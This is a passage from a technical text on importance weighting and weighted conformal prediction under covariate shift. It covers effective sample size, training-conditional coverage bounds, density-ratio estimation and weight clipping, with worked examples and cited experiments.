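Var(R̂) = (E_P[w²ℓ²] − R²)/n = (E_Q[wℓ²] − R²)/n.

The last expression shows that the variance comes mainly from test losses on outcomes with large ratios. In the forms example, E_Q[wℓ²] is 0.462, and damaged forms contribute 0.400 of it. With 1,000 calibration forms, the standard error is 0.021 for a true test error of 0.090. A random sample of 180 labelled test forms would give an equally precise estimate.

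Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of n changes the variance to approximately E_P[w²(ℓ − R)²]/n. If the loss is unrelated to the ratio, this is E_P[w²] times the variance of the loss, divided by n. The ratio has mean 1 and variance χ² under P, so

E_P[w²] = 1 + χ²(Q‖P),

and n weighted calibration examples are worth n/(1 + χ²) labelled test examples. This is where the effective sample size of 524 per 1,000 forms in the previous section comes from. But the loss is related to the ratio in the forms example, because damaged forms have both the largest ratio and the highest error rate. The normalised estimate from 1,000 calibration forms is therefore only as precise as 208 labelled test forms.

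For any loss between 0 and M, the standard error of R̂ is at most M√((1 + χ²)/n), which is 0.044 for the forms. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) shows that, for bounded losses, 1 + χ² appears in both a necessary and a sufficient condition on the sample size.

### Sample sizes for large shifts

When the divergence is large, a sample size based on the variance can be far larger than necessary. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that the required size is roughly exp(KL(Q‖P)), provided that log w varies little under Q compared with its mean. If n = exp(KL + t) for a positive t, the average absolute error of R̂ is at most

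√(E_Q[ℓ²]) · ( e^(−t/4) + 2√(Pr_Q(log w > KL + t/2)) ).

If n is well below exp(KL), the estimate fails even for a loss that always equals 1, because the weights should average 1 but will probably average much less.

One of their examples is equivalent to tossing 100 coins that land heads with probability 0.5 under P and 0.7 under Q. A typical outcome under Q has 70 heads, and its likelihood ratio is 1.4⁷⁰ · 0.6³⁰ ≈ 3,700, which is exp(KL). Outcomes with ratios at least this large have a total probability of about one half under Q but at most 1/3,700 under P, because the ratio averages 1 under P. A calibration sample much smaller than 3,700 will therefore usually contain none of them, and the reweighted average will miss about half of Q. The variance formula gives a required sample size on the order of 1 + χ² = 1.16¹⁰⁰, or 2.8 million.

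The figure of 3,700 is at best a guide to the order of magnitude. Under Q, log w has a standard deviation of 3.9 in this example, and one standard deviation either way gives sample sizes from about 80 to 180,000. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* and Chatterjee and Diaconis also use different measures of accuracy. The difference matters because a few rare samples with enormous weights can dominate the variance even when most samples give good estimates.

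Model errors are often rare, so we usually care about the relative error of R̂. To analyze it, Chatterjee and Diaconis replace Q with Q restricted to the event of interest. In the forms example, the event is a wrong answer, and the formula gives a sample size of about 34 calibration forms, compared with 11 if we could label forms from Q. These sample sizes are only enough to get the right order of magnitude.

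The sample variance is an unreliable test of whether n is large enough. In the coin example, a typical outcome under P has 50 heads and a ratio of 0.00016. The weighted average and its estimated variance both stay close to zero until the sample contains outcomes with large ratios. Chatterjee and Diaconis simulated samples of up to a million draws and found that the estimated standard deviation was unstable and often misleading.

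They suggest checking the largest weight's expected share of the total weight, and treating the sample as adequate when this share is below a threshold such as 0.01. With 1,000 calibration forms, each damaged form has a share of about 10/1,000, which is at that threshold. Like the effective sample size, this check can fail when an important kind of outcome is too rare to appear in the sample. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) proposes an effective sample size based on KL, which is about 826 for 1,000 forms. It is higher than 524 because KL gives less weight to the largest ratios.

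### Weighted conformal prediction

Tibshirani and colleagues use the same weights to build prediction sets. Their method assumes covariate shift, so the ratio w(x) depends only on the input. It works as follows:

1. Compute the score sᵢ and the ratio w(xᵢ) of each calibration example.
2. For a new input x, compute w(x) and the total W = w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x).
3. Give each calibration score sᵢ the share w(xᵢ)/W. Give the remaining share, w(x)/W, to a score of infinity.
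4. Take as the threshold the smallest score at which the shares of all scores up to and including it add up to at least 1 − α.
5. Return every label whose score does not exceed the threshold.

If all the ratios are equal, reweighting gives ordinary split conformal prediction. Multiplying every ratio by the same constant doesn't change the result, so we need to know w only up to a constant factor.

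To see why the method works, suppose we have all n + 1 examples but don't know which one came from Q. Their joint density is the product of their densities under P, times the likelihood ratio of the test example. The probability that a given example is the test example is therefore proportional to its ratio. Tibshirani and colleagues call this property weighted exchangeability. The test score is then a random draw from the n + 1 scores with probabilities w(xᵢ)/W and w(x)/W, so it is at or below their weighted 1 − α quantile with probability at least 1 − α. We can't compute the test score without the label, so we replace it with infinity, which cannot lower the threshold.

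For example, take α = 0.1 and 99 calibration forms: 70 typed, 28 handwritten and 1 damaged. Their ratios add up to 98.6. Suppose the four highest scores belong to handwritten forms and the fifth highest to the damaged form. Ordinary conformal prediction would use the 90th smallest score as its threshold for every new form.

| New form | Ratio | Share given to infinity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
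| Typed | 0.71 | 0.7% | 95th smallest score |
| Handwritten | 1.38 | 1.4% | 95th smallest score |
| Damaged | 10 | 9.2% | 99th smallest score |
| A rarer kind | 12 | 10.8% | infinite |

For a new typed or handwritten form, the threshold can't go below the score of the damaged calibration form, because that form holds about 10% of the total weight. For a new damaged form, the point at infinity already holds 9.2% of the total weight, so even one handwritten score above the threshold would bring the weight above it to more than 10%.

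A ratio of 12 puts more than α of the total weight on infinity. The finite scores then have less than 1 − α of the weight, so no finite threshold is high enough and the set contains every label. This happens whenever w(x) exceeds α/(1 − α) times the sum of the calibration ratios. The sum is close to n, so at α = 0.1 a finite threshold for an input with ratio w requires about 9w calibration examples. If P could not produce the new input, its ratio would be infinite and the set would again contain every label. This protects against inputs that P cannot produce only if we know that their ratio is infinite.

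In the airfoil experiment from the first section, weighting with the true ratio raised average coverage on the shifted data from 82.2% to 90.8%. Coverage also varied more across random splits than it did without a shift. To find out why, Tibshirani and colleagues ran ordinary conformal prediction on unshifted data with the calibration set reduced to the effective sample size. Coverage varied by almost the same amount as it had with weighting, so the smaller effective sample explained the extra variation. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes this loss of reliability as a drawback of weighting.

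Weighting also removes an upper bound on coverage. If no scores are tied, ordinary conformal prediction covers the truth with probability at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). The weighted version has no such bound without further conditions, because a single score can have a large share of the weight.

The likelihood ratio can be simple even when the inputs are complex. Tibshirani and colleagues describe a hospital that wants prediction sets for its patients but won't share each patient's value of one sensitive yes/no characteristic. It tells a second hospital, which has the calibration data, only what fraction of its patients have the characteristic. If patients with the same value of the characteristic have the same distribution of other inputs at both hospitals, the ratio depends only on that value. The second hospital can then compute the ratio for each value from the two hospitals' fractions.

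### Coverage for the calibration sample in hand

Weighted conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over calibration samples, but a practitioner has just one sample and may use its threshold for years. Even without a shift, about half of calibration samples give less coverage than the nominal level when n is large. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, coverage across calibration samples has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points.

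A stronger guarantee, called training-conditional or PAC (probably approximately correct), limits how often this happens. For at least a fraction 1 − δ of calibration samples, the resulting sets must miss the true label at most a fraction α of the time. Without a shift, the miss rate exceeds α + γ for at most a fraction exp(−2nγ²) of calibration samples. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the allowance γ is 0.039, so running the method at a nominal 93.9% certifies 90% coverage.

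*Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) extends such guarantees to weighted conformal prediction, but its bound for this method contains an unknown constant. The bound therefore gives the rate at which the error shrinks but can't be used to certify a particular set. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives a bound with explicit constants and a much shorter proof.

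#### The single-inequality argument

Pournaderi leaves out the new input's own weight, so all test inputs share one threshold τ. This is the smallest calibration score at which the calibration weights, divided by their sum, add up to at least 1 − α. The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose the sets miss the true label under Q more than a fraction α + γ of the time. Then τ is below q, the (1 − α − γ) quantile of the scores under Q. The number q doesn't depend on the calibration sample.
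2. The calibration scores below q therefore include all scores up to τ, so they have at least a fraction 1 − α of the total weight.
3. For each calibration example, let Uᵢ = wᵢ(1 − (1 − α)) = αwᵢ if its score is below q, and Uᵢ = −(1 − α)wᵢ otherwise. Step 2 says that the average of the Uᵢ is at least zero.
4. The expected value of Uᵢ is the probability under Q of a score below q, minus (1 − α). This is at most −γ. The average of n independent, bounded quantities has therefore exceeded its expected value by at least γ, and a standard inequality limits the probability of this.

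This proof only has to bound the error at one fixed number, q, whereas earlier proofs bounded it at every possible threshold at once. It also doesn't need a separate bound on the sum of the weights.

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the Uᵢ, which is at most w_max, and bounds the probability by

exp(−2nγ²/w_max²).

Bernstein's inequality also uses their variance. Misses are rare when α is small, so the variance is much smaller than the range suggests, and the bound becomes

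exp( −nγ² / (2w_max α(1 − α) + (8/3)w_max γ) ).

Suppose α = δ = 0.05 and the likelihood ratio is at most 4. The allowance γ must be below α, since otherwise the nominal level would reach 100% and the set would contain every label. Getting γ below α takes about 9,600 calibration examples with Hoeffding's inequality, 16 times as many as without a shift, and about 1,100 with Bernstein's inequality.

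The shared threshold does not guarantee average coverage at the nominal level. In *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, Pournaderi (2026) gives an example with ten equally weighted calibration scores and a nominal level of 90%. The threshold is the ninth smallest score, and average coverage is 9/11, or 82%. Adding a point at infinity with the same weight as each score raises the threshold to the tenth score and average coverage to 10/11. Including weight at infinity never shrinks the prediction sets, so Pournaderi's upper bounds on the miss rate also apply to the original method of Tibshirani and colleagues, which includes it.

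#### Why the cost depends on a tail average

The maximum ratio still appears in both bounds, although it may apply to very few test inputs. A closer look at the variance of the Uᵢ removes it from the main term. Their second moment is

E_P[U²] = α²(1 + χ²) + (1 − 2α) · E_Q[w; score ≥ q],

where the last expectation adds up the ratio over test outcomes with scores of at least q. These are roughly the fraction α of test outcomes that fall outside the prediction set. We don't know which outcomes they are, but the sum is largest if they are the ones with the largest ratios. Let T be the average ratio over the fraction α of test data where the ratio is largest. Then the second moment is at most about

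V = α²(1 + χ²) + α(1 − 2α)T,

and for large n the allowance is about √(2V log(1/δ)/n). The maximum ratio remains only in a smaller term that shrinks like 1/n.

In Pournaderi's main example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the training and calibration population and about 1% of the test population. The likelihood ratio is 21 in the subgroup and 0.99 elsewhere, so the chi-squared divergence is only 0.2. With α = 0.05, the tail average T is the average ratio over the 1% of test data in the subgroup and another 4% with a ratio of 0.99, which gives T = 5.2. V is then 0.24, compared with 1.0 when it is computed from the maximum ratio.

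With 5,000 calibration examples and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives an allowance of 36 percentage points, and Bernstein's inequality with the maximum ratio gives 5.5 points. Both exceed α, so neither can certify a useful prediction set. Using the tail average instead reduces the allowance to 1.7 points, so running the method at a nominal coverage of 96.7% certifies 95% coverage.

In the forms example, the tail average is no smaller than the maximum ratio. Damaged forms make up 10% of test forms, so at α = 0.1 both equal 10. In general, the tail average helps when inputs with very large ratios make up much less than α of the test data.

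To use the bound, a practitioner needs χ², T, an upper limit on the ratio, and the ratio at each calibration example. If they don't fully know the calibration input distribution, they have to estimate χ² and T from additional unlabelled inputs, and the guarantee must also account for the estimation error.

### Lower bounds in terms of chi-squared

No choice of threshold can avoid the cost of the shift entirely. Pournaderi proves that, for any pair of input distributions with a bounded ratio and any rule for choosing a threshold, some relation between inputs and scores makes the coverage differ from 1 − α by at least

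(1/(4√2)) · √((1 + χ²)α(1 − α)/n)

for at least a quarter of calibration samples, once n is large enough. The proof constructs two score distributions that are hard to distinguish from n calibration examples but need different thresholds. The numerical limit is small: in the subgroup example with n = 5,000, it is only 0.06 percentage points. Its value is in showing that the error must grow with 1 + χ².

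*Conformalized Quantile Regression and Minimax Limits of Fixed-Score Calibration* (Isaev, Conrad and colleagues, 2026) contains a constructed problem with the same dependence, in which all test inputs are identical. The best possible expected error in that problem is between two constant multiples of √((1 + χ²)/n), so the effective calibration sample size is n/(1 + χ²). If the test inputs instead take K different values and each needs its own threshold, that effective sample is divided among them.

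The upper and lower bounds still differ, because V contains the tail average and the lower bound does not. V is the weighted threshold's exact large-sample variance in the worst case, where the test examples with the highest scores also have the largest ratios. If scores and ratios are unrelated, the variance falls to α(1 − α)(1 + χ²). It is an open question whether another method could achieve this lower variance in every case.

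In *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, Pournaderi shows that the error in the weighted score distribution shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√n, where n is the sample size, if and only if the chi-squared divergence is finite. The likelihood ratio itself can be unbounded. The divergence is infinite for the two normal distributions in the first section. Weighted conformal prediction still has the right coverage on average in that case, but coverage for a particular calibration sample approaches its target more slowly.

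### Rejection sampling

Another way to use a known ratio is to discard some calibration examples at random. In 2021, Park and co-authors proposed keeping each example with probability w(xᵢ)/w_max. The kept examples are an exact sample from the test distribution Q, so an ordinary binomial confidence bound applies to them. Because w averages to 1 under P, the expected fraction kept is 1/w_max.

From 1,000 calibration forms, rejection sampling keeps all 10 damaged forms and, on average, 50 of the 700 typed forms and 40 of the 290 handwritten ones. Certifying 90% coverage at δ = 0.05 then requires a threshold that at most 4 of the 100 remaining scores exceed, which means 96% coverage on those scores. Pournaderi's formula for the weighted threshold requires 97.7%. Rejection sampling gives smaller sets here, even though it discards 90% of the data, because the exact binomial bound is tighter than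 Bernstein's inequality.

The comparison reverses when the largest ratios are rare in the test data. For small α and δ = 0.05, Pournaderi estimates that the weighted threshold needs a smaller allowance when the tail average is below about 0.45 times the maximum ratio. In the subgroup example, the tail average is a quarter of the maximum, and rejection sampling keeps only about 5% of the calibration data.

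Pournaderi tested both methods on simulated regression data with a subgroup of this kind and α = δ = 0.05. The next table gives the median interval width relative to the weighted method with no allowance, which does not provide the stronger guarantee. The table also includes two methods based on bounds from the second section. One divides the tolerated miss rate by the maximum ratio, and the other subtracts the total variation distance (0.01 here) from the tolerated miss rate.

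| Method | 2,000 examples | 5,000 examples | 20,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted threshold with tail average | 1.23 | 1.12 | 1.05 |
| Rejection sampling | 1.37 | 1.18 | 1.08 |
| Unweighted, α divided by maximum ratio | 1.99 | 1.88 | 1.82 |
| Unweighted, α minus total variation | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.07 |

For the two smaller samples, ignoring the ratios and allowing for the total variation distance gives the narrowest intervals. Knowing the ratio exactly helps little until the calibration sample includes enough examples from the subgroup, and a sample of 5,000 contains only two or three. The total variation allowance does not shrink as n grows, so the weighted threshold eventually does better. In another simulation, the shift was smooth and the tail average nearly equalled the maximum ratio of 4. Rejection sampling gave narrower intervals there, at 1.10 compared with 1.15 for 2,000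 examples.

Two people who use rejection sampling on the same calibration data also get different prediction sets, because they discard different examples. Pournaderi reran rejection sampling 300 times on one calibration set of 5,000 examples from the subgroup simulation. Coverage ranged from 93.3% to 98.8%, and interval widths ranged from 0.84 to 1.27 times the width from the weighted threshold.

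### When labels given inputs change

The prediction-set methods above all assume covariate shift, because weights based on inputs can't correct for a change in the distribution of labels given the inputs. If the input distribution stays the same, the likelihood ratio between the input distributions is 1 everywhere and weighting does nothing, however much the error rate has risen.

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang et al., 2026) compares a correctable shift with an uncorrectable one. The experiments use CLINC150, a dataset of requests to a virtual assistant, and a classifier has to identify what the user wants. Some requests are out of scope, meaning they match none of the known intents. The system answers only when a confidence score exceeds a threshold, and the threshold must come with a certificate that at least 90% of the system's answers are correct. The experiments cover five trained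 models, with 30 random data splits each.

In the first kind of shift, the share of out-of-scope requests rises from about 6% in the original evaluation data to 30%. The requests within each group do not change, so the correct weight depends only on whether a request is in scope. In the second kind, the requests stay the same, but the researchers turn a fraction of the confident correct answers into errors. This fraction is the severity of the shift.

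| Shift | Response | Answers that are correct | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% out of scope | Keep the old threshold | 75.3% | – |
| 30% out of scope | Reweight with exact ratios | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% out of scope | Reweight with estimated ratios | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| 5% of confident answers become wrong | Recalibrate with new labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| 10% of confident answers become wrong | Recalibrate with new labels | – | 0% |

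Under the first shift, exact reweighting lets the system meet its target again, but it then answers fewer than half of the requests. With estimated ratios, it answers more requests but misses the target. Under the second shift, input ratios carry no information about the problem, and only new labels help. At a severity of 10%, even new labels are not enough, because no threshold passes the certification test in any repetition and the system answers no requests.

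Testing the covariate shift assumption also requires test labels. If the assumption holds, the reweighted calibration scores should have the same distribution as the scores of labelled test data, apart from sampling error. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* derives a two-sample check of this kind. Such a check can miss important changes. For the redesigned form in the first section, reweighting understates the test error by 2 percentage points, but with 10,000 calibration forms and 1,000 labelled test forms, this difference is only 1.7 standard errors.

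Comparing error rates within each type of form is more sensitive. With the same data, the redesign's 5-point rise in the error rate on handwritten forms is 2.7 standard errors, because the comparison avoids the sampling error from other types and the large weights of damaged forms. This method works only if the practitioner looks at a grouping in which the change is concentrated.

Smaller changes can go unnoticed for a long time. Priye and colleagues ran a monitor that obtained labels for 5% of requests and tracked two warning signals. When 2.5% of confident answers had become wrong, the monitor detected the change within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

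## Estimating the likelihood ratio and clipping it

In the virtual-assistant experiment, exact ratios brought the system back above its 90% target, but estimated ratios did not. Most practitioners have to estimate the ratio from unlabelled inputs from P and Q, so they need to know how much an error in the estimate can reduce coverage. We assume covariate shift throughout.

### Fitting a ratio from two unlabelled samples

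The usual methods fit the likelihood ratio directly, because estimating the two densities separately and dividing them can cause a large error in the ratio when the denominator is small, even if the error in the denominator is also small.

The first is the classifier from the section on checking support. Its predicted probability π(x) that an input is a test input is converted into the ratio (n/m) · π/(1 − π), where n and m are the numbers of calibration and test inputs. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki et al., 2024) applies this method to US census data. It uses the fitted ratios to recalibrate a model's confidence scores for the test distribution, then estimates the model's accuracy from those scores. The classifier must give accurate probabilities as well as a good ranking, because the conversion magnifies errors when π is near 1. For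 example, a damaged form has a true ratio of 10, so with equally large samples its correct probability is 10/11, or about 0.909. A predicted probability of 0.95 would give a ratio of 19.

Least-squares importance fitting (LSIF) needs no classifier. Among a set of candidate functions g, it picks the one that minimises

R(g) = ½E_P[g²] − E_Q[g].

We can estimate both terms from unlabelled inputs. To see why the true ratio is the minimiser, rewrite the second term with the change-of-measure identity, E_Q[g] = E_P[w · g], and complete the square:

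R(g) = ½E_P[(g − w)²] − ½E_P[w²].

The last term does not depend on g, so minimising R minimises the mean squared error of g, even though we never observe w. This step requires E_P[w²], and therefore the chi-squared divergence, to be finite. If the inputs fall into a few categories, the solution for each category is its share of the test sample divided by its share of the calibration sample. If a category appears only in the test sample, raising g there lowers R without limit, so R has no minimum.

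The KL-based method maximises E_Q[log g] among functions with E_P[g] = 1. If Q_g is P reweighted by g, then E_Q[log g] = KL(Q‖P) − KL(Q‖Q_g), which is largest when Q_g = Q.

Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks Under Covariate Shift*, note that a variational formula for f-divergences unifies several of these methods. The formula comes from the fact that a convex function lies above its tangents, so f(w) ≥ f(g) + f'(g)(w − g) for any positive g. Averaging over P gives

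D_f(Q‖P) ≥ E_Q[f'(g)] − E_P[g f'(g) − f(g)],

with equality at g = w. Maximising the right side therefore estimates the ratio and the divergence together. Each choice of f gives a different fitting method.

| f(t) | Quantity to maximise, up to a constant | Method |
|---|---|---|
| ½(t − 1)² | E_Q[g] − ½E_P[g²] | Least squares |
| t log t | E_Q[log g] − E_P[g] | KL-based, without the constraint |
| t log t − (1 + t) log((1 + t)/2) | E_Q[log π] + E_P[log(1 − π)], with π = g/(1 + g) | Classifier with logarithmic loss and equal samples |

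The averages in the table are over the whole distributions, but training uses finite samples. Two samples of continuous inputs usually have no points in common, so a flexible model can make g huge at every test point and tiny at every calibration point. *Bounds on Lp Errors in Density Ratio Estimation via f-Divergence Loss Functions* (Kitazawa, 2025) shows that the training loss can then fall without limit. In practice, people stop training when the loss on held-out data stops improving.

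### From an error in the ratio to a loss of coverage

Suppose we run weighted conformal prediction with a fitted ratio ŵ that averages 1 under P. Its guarantee then holds for the distribution Q̂ obtained by reweighting P with ŵ. Coverage is the probability of an event, so its values under Q and Q̂ differ by at most the total variation distance between them:

loss of coverage ≤ ½E_P[∣ŵ − w∣].

Lei and Candès (2020) proved this bound for average coverage in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*. Pournaderi extends it to the coverage obtained from a particular calibration sample, where the same loss is added to the usual sampling error.

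The factor of one half applies only if ŵ averages 1 under P. The earlier sample of 1,000 calibration forms happened to contain 5 damaged forms instead of 10, so the estimated ratio for damaged forms was 20. Half the average absolute error of the raw estimates is 0.052. But the raw estimates average 1.10 under P, and after normalisation Q̂ contains 18.2% damaged forms instead of 10%. Its total variation distance from Q is therefore 0.082, which exceeds 0.052. Without normalisation, the safe limit is the full average absolute error, which is 0.103 here.

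The bound assumes that the error in the ratio falls where it does the most harm. Pournaderi shows that only the part of the error related to the score matters, and that the actual loss can be a tenth of the total variation distance. Lou and Luo (2026), in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, bound the loss by the average absolute error of the ratio times half the difference between the highest and lowest miss rates across inputs. Setting this difference to 1, its maximum, gives the bound of Lei and Candès. If the prediction set contains only the model's answer, the miss rates on the three kinds of form run from 2% to 40%. The bound is then 0.165 · 0.19 = 0.031, and the actual difference in miss rate between Q̂ and Q is 0.029. A score that adapts well to each input reduces the harm from a poor ratio.

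The average error is hard to verify, and Lou and Luo describe it as unidentifiable, although a collapse in the effective sample size can reveal a bad fit. If a range for the ratio is available at each input, that range can be used instead. Pournaderi gives the lowest plausible weights to calibration examples with scores up to a candidate threshold, and the highest to examples with higher scores. The resulting threshold is never below the one that the true ratio would give, so the guarantee still holds, but the sets can be larger.

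#### Using the calibration inputs twice

These results assume that we fit the ratio on data separate from the labelled calibration examples. Reusing the calibration inputs breaks that assumption but can improve the estimate. In the sample with 5 damaged forms, the true weight of 10 gives these forms half the influence they should have. If the error rate on each type of form equals its true value, the reweighted error is 0.070. The fitted weight of 20 makes up for the shortage of damaged forms and gives the correct error, 0.090.

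In *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, Pournaderi proves that this can also happen with conformal thresholds. For parametric ratio models and large samples, coverage can vary less with the fitted ratio than with the true one. Resampling the data measures that variation correctly only if we refit the ratio each time instead of holding the weights fixed.

### Why large ratios are hard to fit

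Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, construct a shift in which some test inputs, say 10%, come from a tiny region and the rest follow P. As the region shrinks, the likelihood ratio inside it grows without limit, but the total variation distance stays below 0.1.

Suppose the region has probability 1 in 10,000 under P, and we have 1,000 inputs from each distribution. About 100 test inputs fall in the region, but there is a 90% chance that no calibration input does. If none does, least squares gives the region the largest ratio the candidates allow. If the candidates must average 1 under P, the estimated ratio is 10,000 inside the region and 0 everywhere else. The true values are about 1,000 and 0.9. The average absolute error is 1.8, so the bound allows a coverage loss of 90 percentage points.

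The danger remains even when the true ratio is known. If the region has probability 1 in 100,000, its true ratio is about 10,000. About 1% of calibration sets of 1,000 inputs contain an input from the region, and that input has 92% of the total weight. If its score is among the lowest, the threshold for 90% coverage drops to that score, and the actual coverage can be about 10%.

Kitazawa studies how the error depends on the size of the shift. For N inputs from each distribution in d dimensions, the theorem gives a lower bound on (E_P[∣ŵ − w∣ᵏ])^(1/k) proportional to

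N^(−1/d) · ( (1/L) · exp( ((k − 1)/k) · KL(Q‖P) − 1 ) − C ).

Here L limits how fast log w changes, and C depends on the smoothness of the fitted function and the size of the input space. (The theorem's summary version has KL(P‖Q), but the derivation gives KL(Q‖P).) The exponential comes from Jensen's inequality, which bounds (E_P[wᵏ])^(1/k) from below. For the root mean squared error, k = 2 and the exponential factor is exp(KL/2), so raising the KL divergence from 2 to 10 multiplies this factor by about 55. Because of the factor N^(−1/d), halving the error takes 32 times as much data in 5 dimensions and about 10¹⁵ times as much in 50.

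The theorem has a serious gap because it assumes that log w differs between any two inputs by at least a fixed multiple of their distance. The theorem is about three or more dimensions, and a continuous function on a region with that many dimensions can't satisfy this condition because it takes the same value at many different points. The experiments are better evidence. Kitazawa generated 100 five-dimensional datasets at each of eight KL divergences from 1 to 14 and fitted neural networks to them. The errors for k = 2 and k = 3 rose steeply with the divergence, while the average absolute error (k = 1) rose only mildly. With the divergence fixed at 3, all three errors grew as the dimension rose from 50 to 200.

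Coverage depends on the average absolute error, which is at most 2 for ratios that average 1. But least squares controls the squared error, and the usual bound on the absolute error is the square root of a bound on the squared error. This bound is useless when a few huge ratios dominate the squared error.

### Clipping the ratio

The remedy of Wang and Goel is to stop trying to learn the huge values. Choose a clipping level B of at least 1 and fit the clipped ratio w_B = min(w, B). In outline:

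1. Replace every candidate function g by min(g, B), and minimise the least-squares objective over these clipped candidates.
2. Estimate the clipping bias, the amount of test probability that clipping removes, as one minus the average fitted ratio on fresh calibration inputs.
3. Run weighted conformal prediction with the fitted ratio, and raise the target coverage by the estimated bias.

Step 1 works because R(g) is the squared distance from g to w plus a constant. The permitted function closest to w equals w where w is at most B and equals B elsewhere, so the minimiser is w_B. Wang and Goel also show that the mean squared distance from any clipped candidate g to w_B is at most 2(R(g) − R(w_B)), so a nearly optimal fit is close to w_B.

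This differs from fitting an ordinary ratio and clipping it afterwards, which Tibshirani and colleagues did as a precaution. Extreme values may distort the rest of the fit before they are clipped. However, clipping during the fit generally makes the problem non-convex, even for linear models. The problem is still easy when there are only a few categories. Each category gets the smaller of B and its usual ratio of shares, and a category with no calibration inputs gets B.

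For step 2, note that clipping only ever lowers the ratio, so when Q ≪ P the average absolute error it causes is

E_P[(w − B)₊] = E_P[w] − E_P[w_B] = 1 − E_P[w_B],

where (w − B)₊ is w − B if that is positive and 0 otherwise. We can thus measure the missing large values without estimating any of them, by averaging a quantity that never exceeds B.

Step 3 follows from the coverage bound. If the fitted ratio differs from w_B by at most η on average, it differs from w by at most η plus the bias. The clipped ratio does not average 1, so the bound uses the full error rather than half of it. To allow for errors in both the fit and the estimated bias, Wang and Goel add a further 3η to the target for average coverage, or 5η for a guarantee that holds for most calibration samples. If no candidate matches w_B well, coverage can still fall short by an amount that cannot be determined from the data.

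In the forms example with a tolerated miss rate of 10%, the choice of B has these effects:

| Clipping level B | Bias | Raised target | Effective size of 1,000 calibration forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | impossible | 974 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 98% | 892 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 95% | 779 |
| 10 (no clipping) | 0 | 90% | 524 |

The sample sizes the theory requires depend on B but not on how large the true ratio gets. Even so, with B = 5, η = 0.01 and 95% confidence, the constants in the proof require about 35 million labelled calibration examples and more than 10¹⁵ unlabelled ones. The theorem explains why clipping helps, but it needs too much data for anyone to certify a real system with it. For a known ratio, Pournaderi replaces the theorem's allowance for sampling error with the one from the previous section, based on the tail average, which is feasible with a few thousand labelled examples.

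#### A ratio with an infinite second moment

Wang and Goel give an example that suits clipping well, in which the input is uniform on the unit interval under P and the ratio is w(x) = 1/(2√x). The ratio averages 1 under P, but E_P[w²] is the integral of 1/(4x) over the interval, which is infinite. The chi-squared divergence is therefore infinite, and neither least squares nor the variance formulas for reweighting apply.

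The ratio exceeds t when x is below 1/(4t²), which has probability 1/(4t²) under P for t ≥ ½. Integrating this probability from B upwards gives the bias:

E_P[(w − B)₊] = ∫_B^∞ 1/(4t²) dt = 1/(4B).

Clipping at B = 25 changes the ratio for 1 in 2,500 calibration inputs and 2% of test inputs, and the bias is 0.01. The second moment of the clipped ratio is ¼ + ½ log(2B), which is 2.2 at B = 25, so 1,000 calibration examples have an effective size of about 440. Raising B to 100 reduces the bias to 0.0025 and still leaves an effective size of about 340, because the second moment grows only logarithmically with B. Ordinary conformal prediction, which ignores the shift, could lose up to 25 percentage points of coverage here.

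### The iWildCam experiment

Wang and Goel tested the method on iWildCam, a collection of 203,029 photographs from wildlife cameras around the world. The model must identify which of 182 species each photograph shows. The test photographs come from camera locations that do not appear in the training data, so the cameras, lighting and backgrounds differ.

In each of 30 trials, the researchers sampled 20 training locations and 20 test locations. They used half of the test photographs, without labels, to fit the ratio, and the other half to measure coverage against a target of 80%. They fitted the classifier and the ratio as simple models on top of the internal representation of a pretrained network.

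Ordinary conformal prediction's coverage fell well short of the 80% target on average. Weighted conformal prediction came close to the target on average, with or without clipping, as did a competing method based on regularised quantile regression. Coverage stayed closest to the target from trial to trial when weighted conformal prediction was used with clipping.

The researchers also varied B. Average coverage stayed near 80% for the smaller values but fell significantly short at B = 40 and B = 80. The difficulty of learning large ratios may explain part of this shortfall but not all of it, because clipping at 80 should behave much like not clipping at all, and the unclipped method met the target on average. Wang and Goel do not explain the difference, but the non-convex fit may have reached a poor solution.

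Small values of B did worse on another dataset, where the task was to predict violent crime rates in 1,994 US communities. Each shift ran from communities with a below-median share of one racial group to communities with an above-median share. For the shift towards larger Black populations, every method except the unclipped one and clipping with a high B fell far short of the target. The authors suggest that the candidate ratios fitted this shift poorly.

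### The clipping bias as an f-divergence

The function f(t) = (t − B)₊ is convex, and f(1) = 0 for any B ≥ 1, so the clipping bias E_P[(w − B)₊] is an f-divergence, as Wang and Goel note. At B = 1 it equals total variation. Wang and Goel assume Q ≪ P throughout, but we can drop this assumption in a few lines by using the general definition of an f-divergence.

The slope at infinity is 1, because (t − B)/t approaches 1 as t grows. If Q has uncovered mass ε, the covered part of the ratio averages 1 − ε under P, and

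D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[(w − B)₊] + ε = (1 − ε − E_P[w_B]) + ε = 1 − E_P[w_B].

So the formula in step 2 already counts all of the uncovered mass, provided we have the true ratio. With 5% web forms, the biases in the table become 0.225, 0.125, 0.095 and 0.050, and the bias can't fall below 0.05 however large B is.

The coverage correction survives as well. Let μ = E_P[w_B], and let Q_B be P reweighted by w_B/μ. For any event A, such as the true label being in the prediction set,

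Q(A) ≥ E_P[w_B · 1_A] = μ · Q_B(A) ≥ Q_B(A) − (1 − μ),

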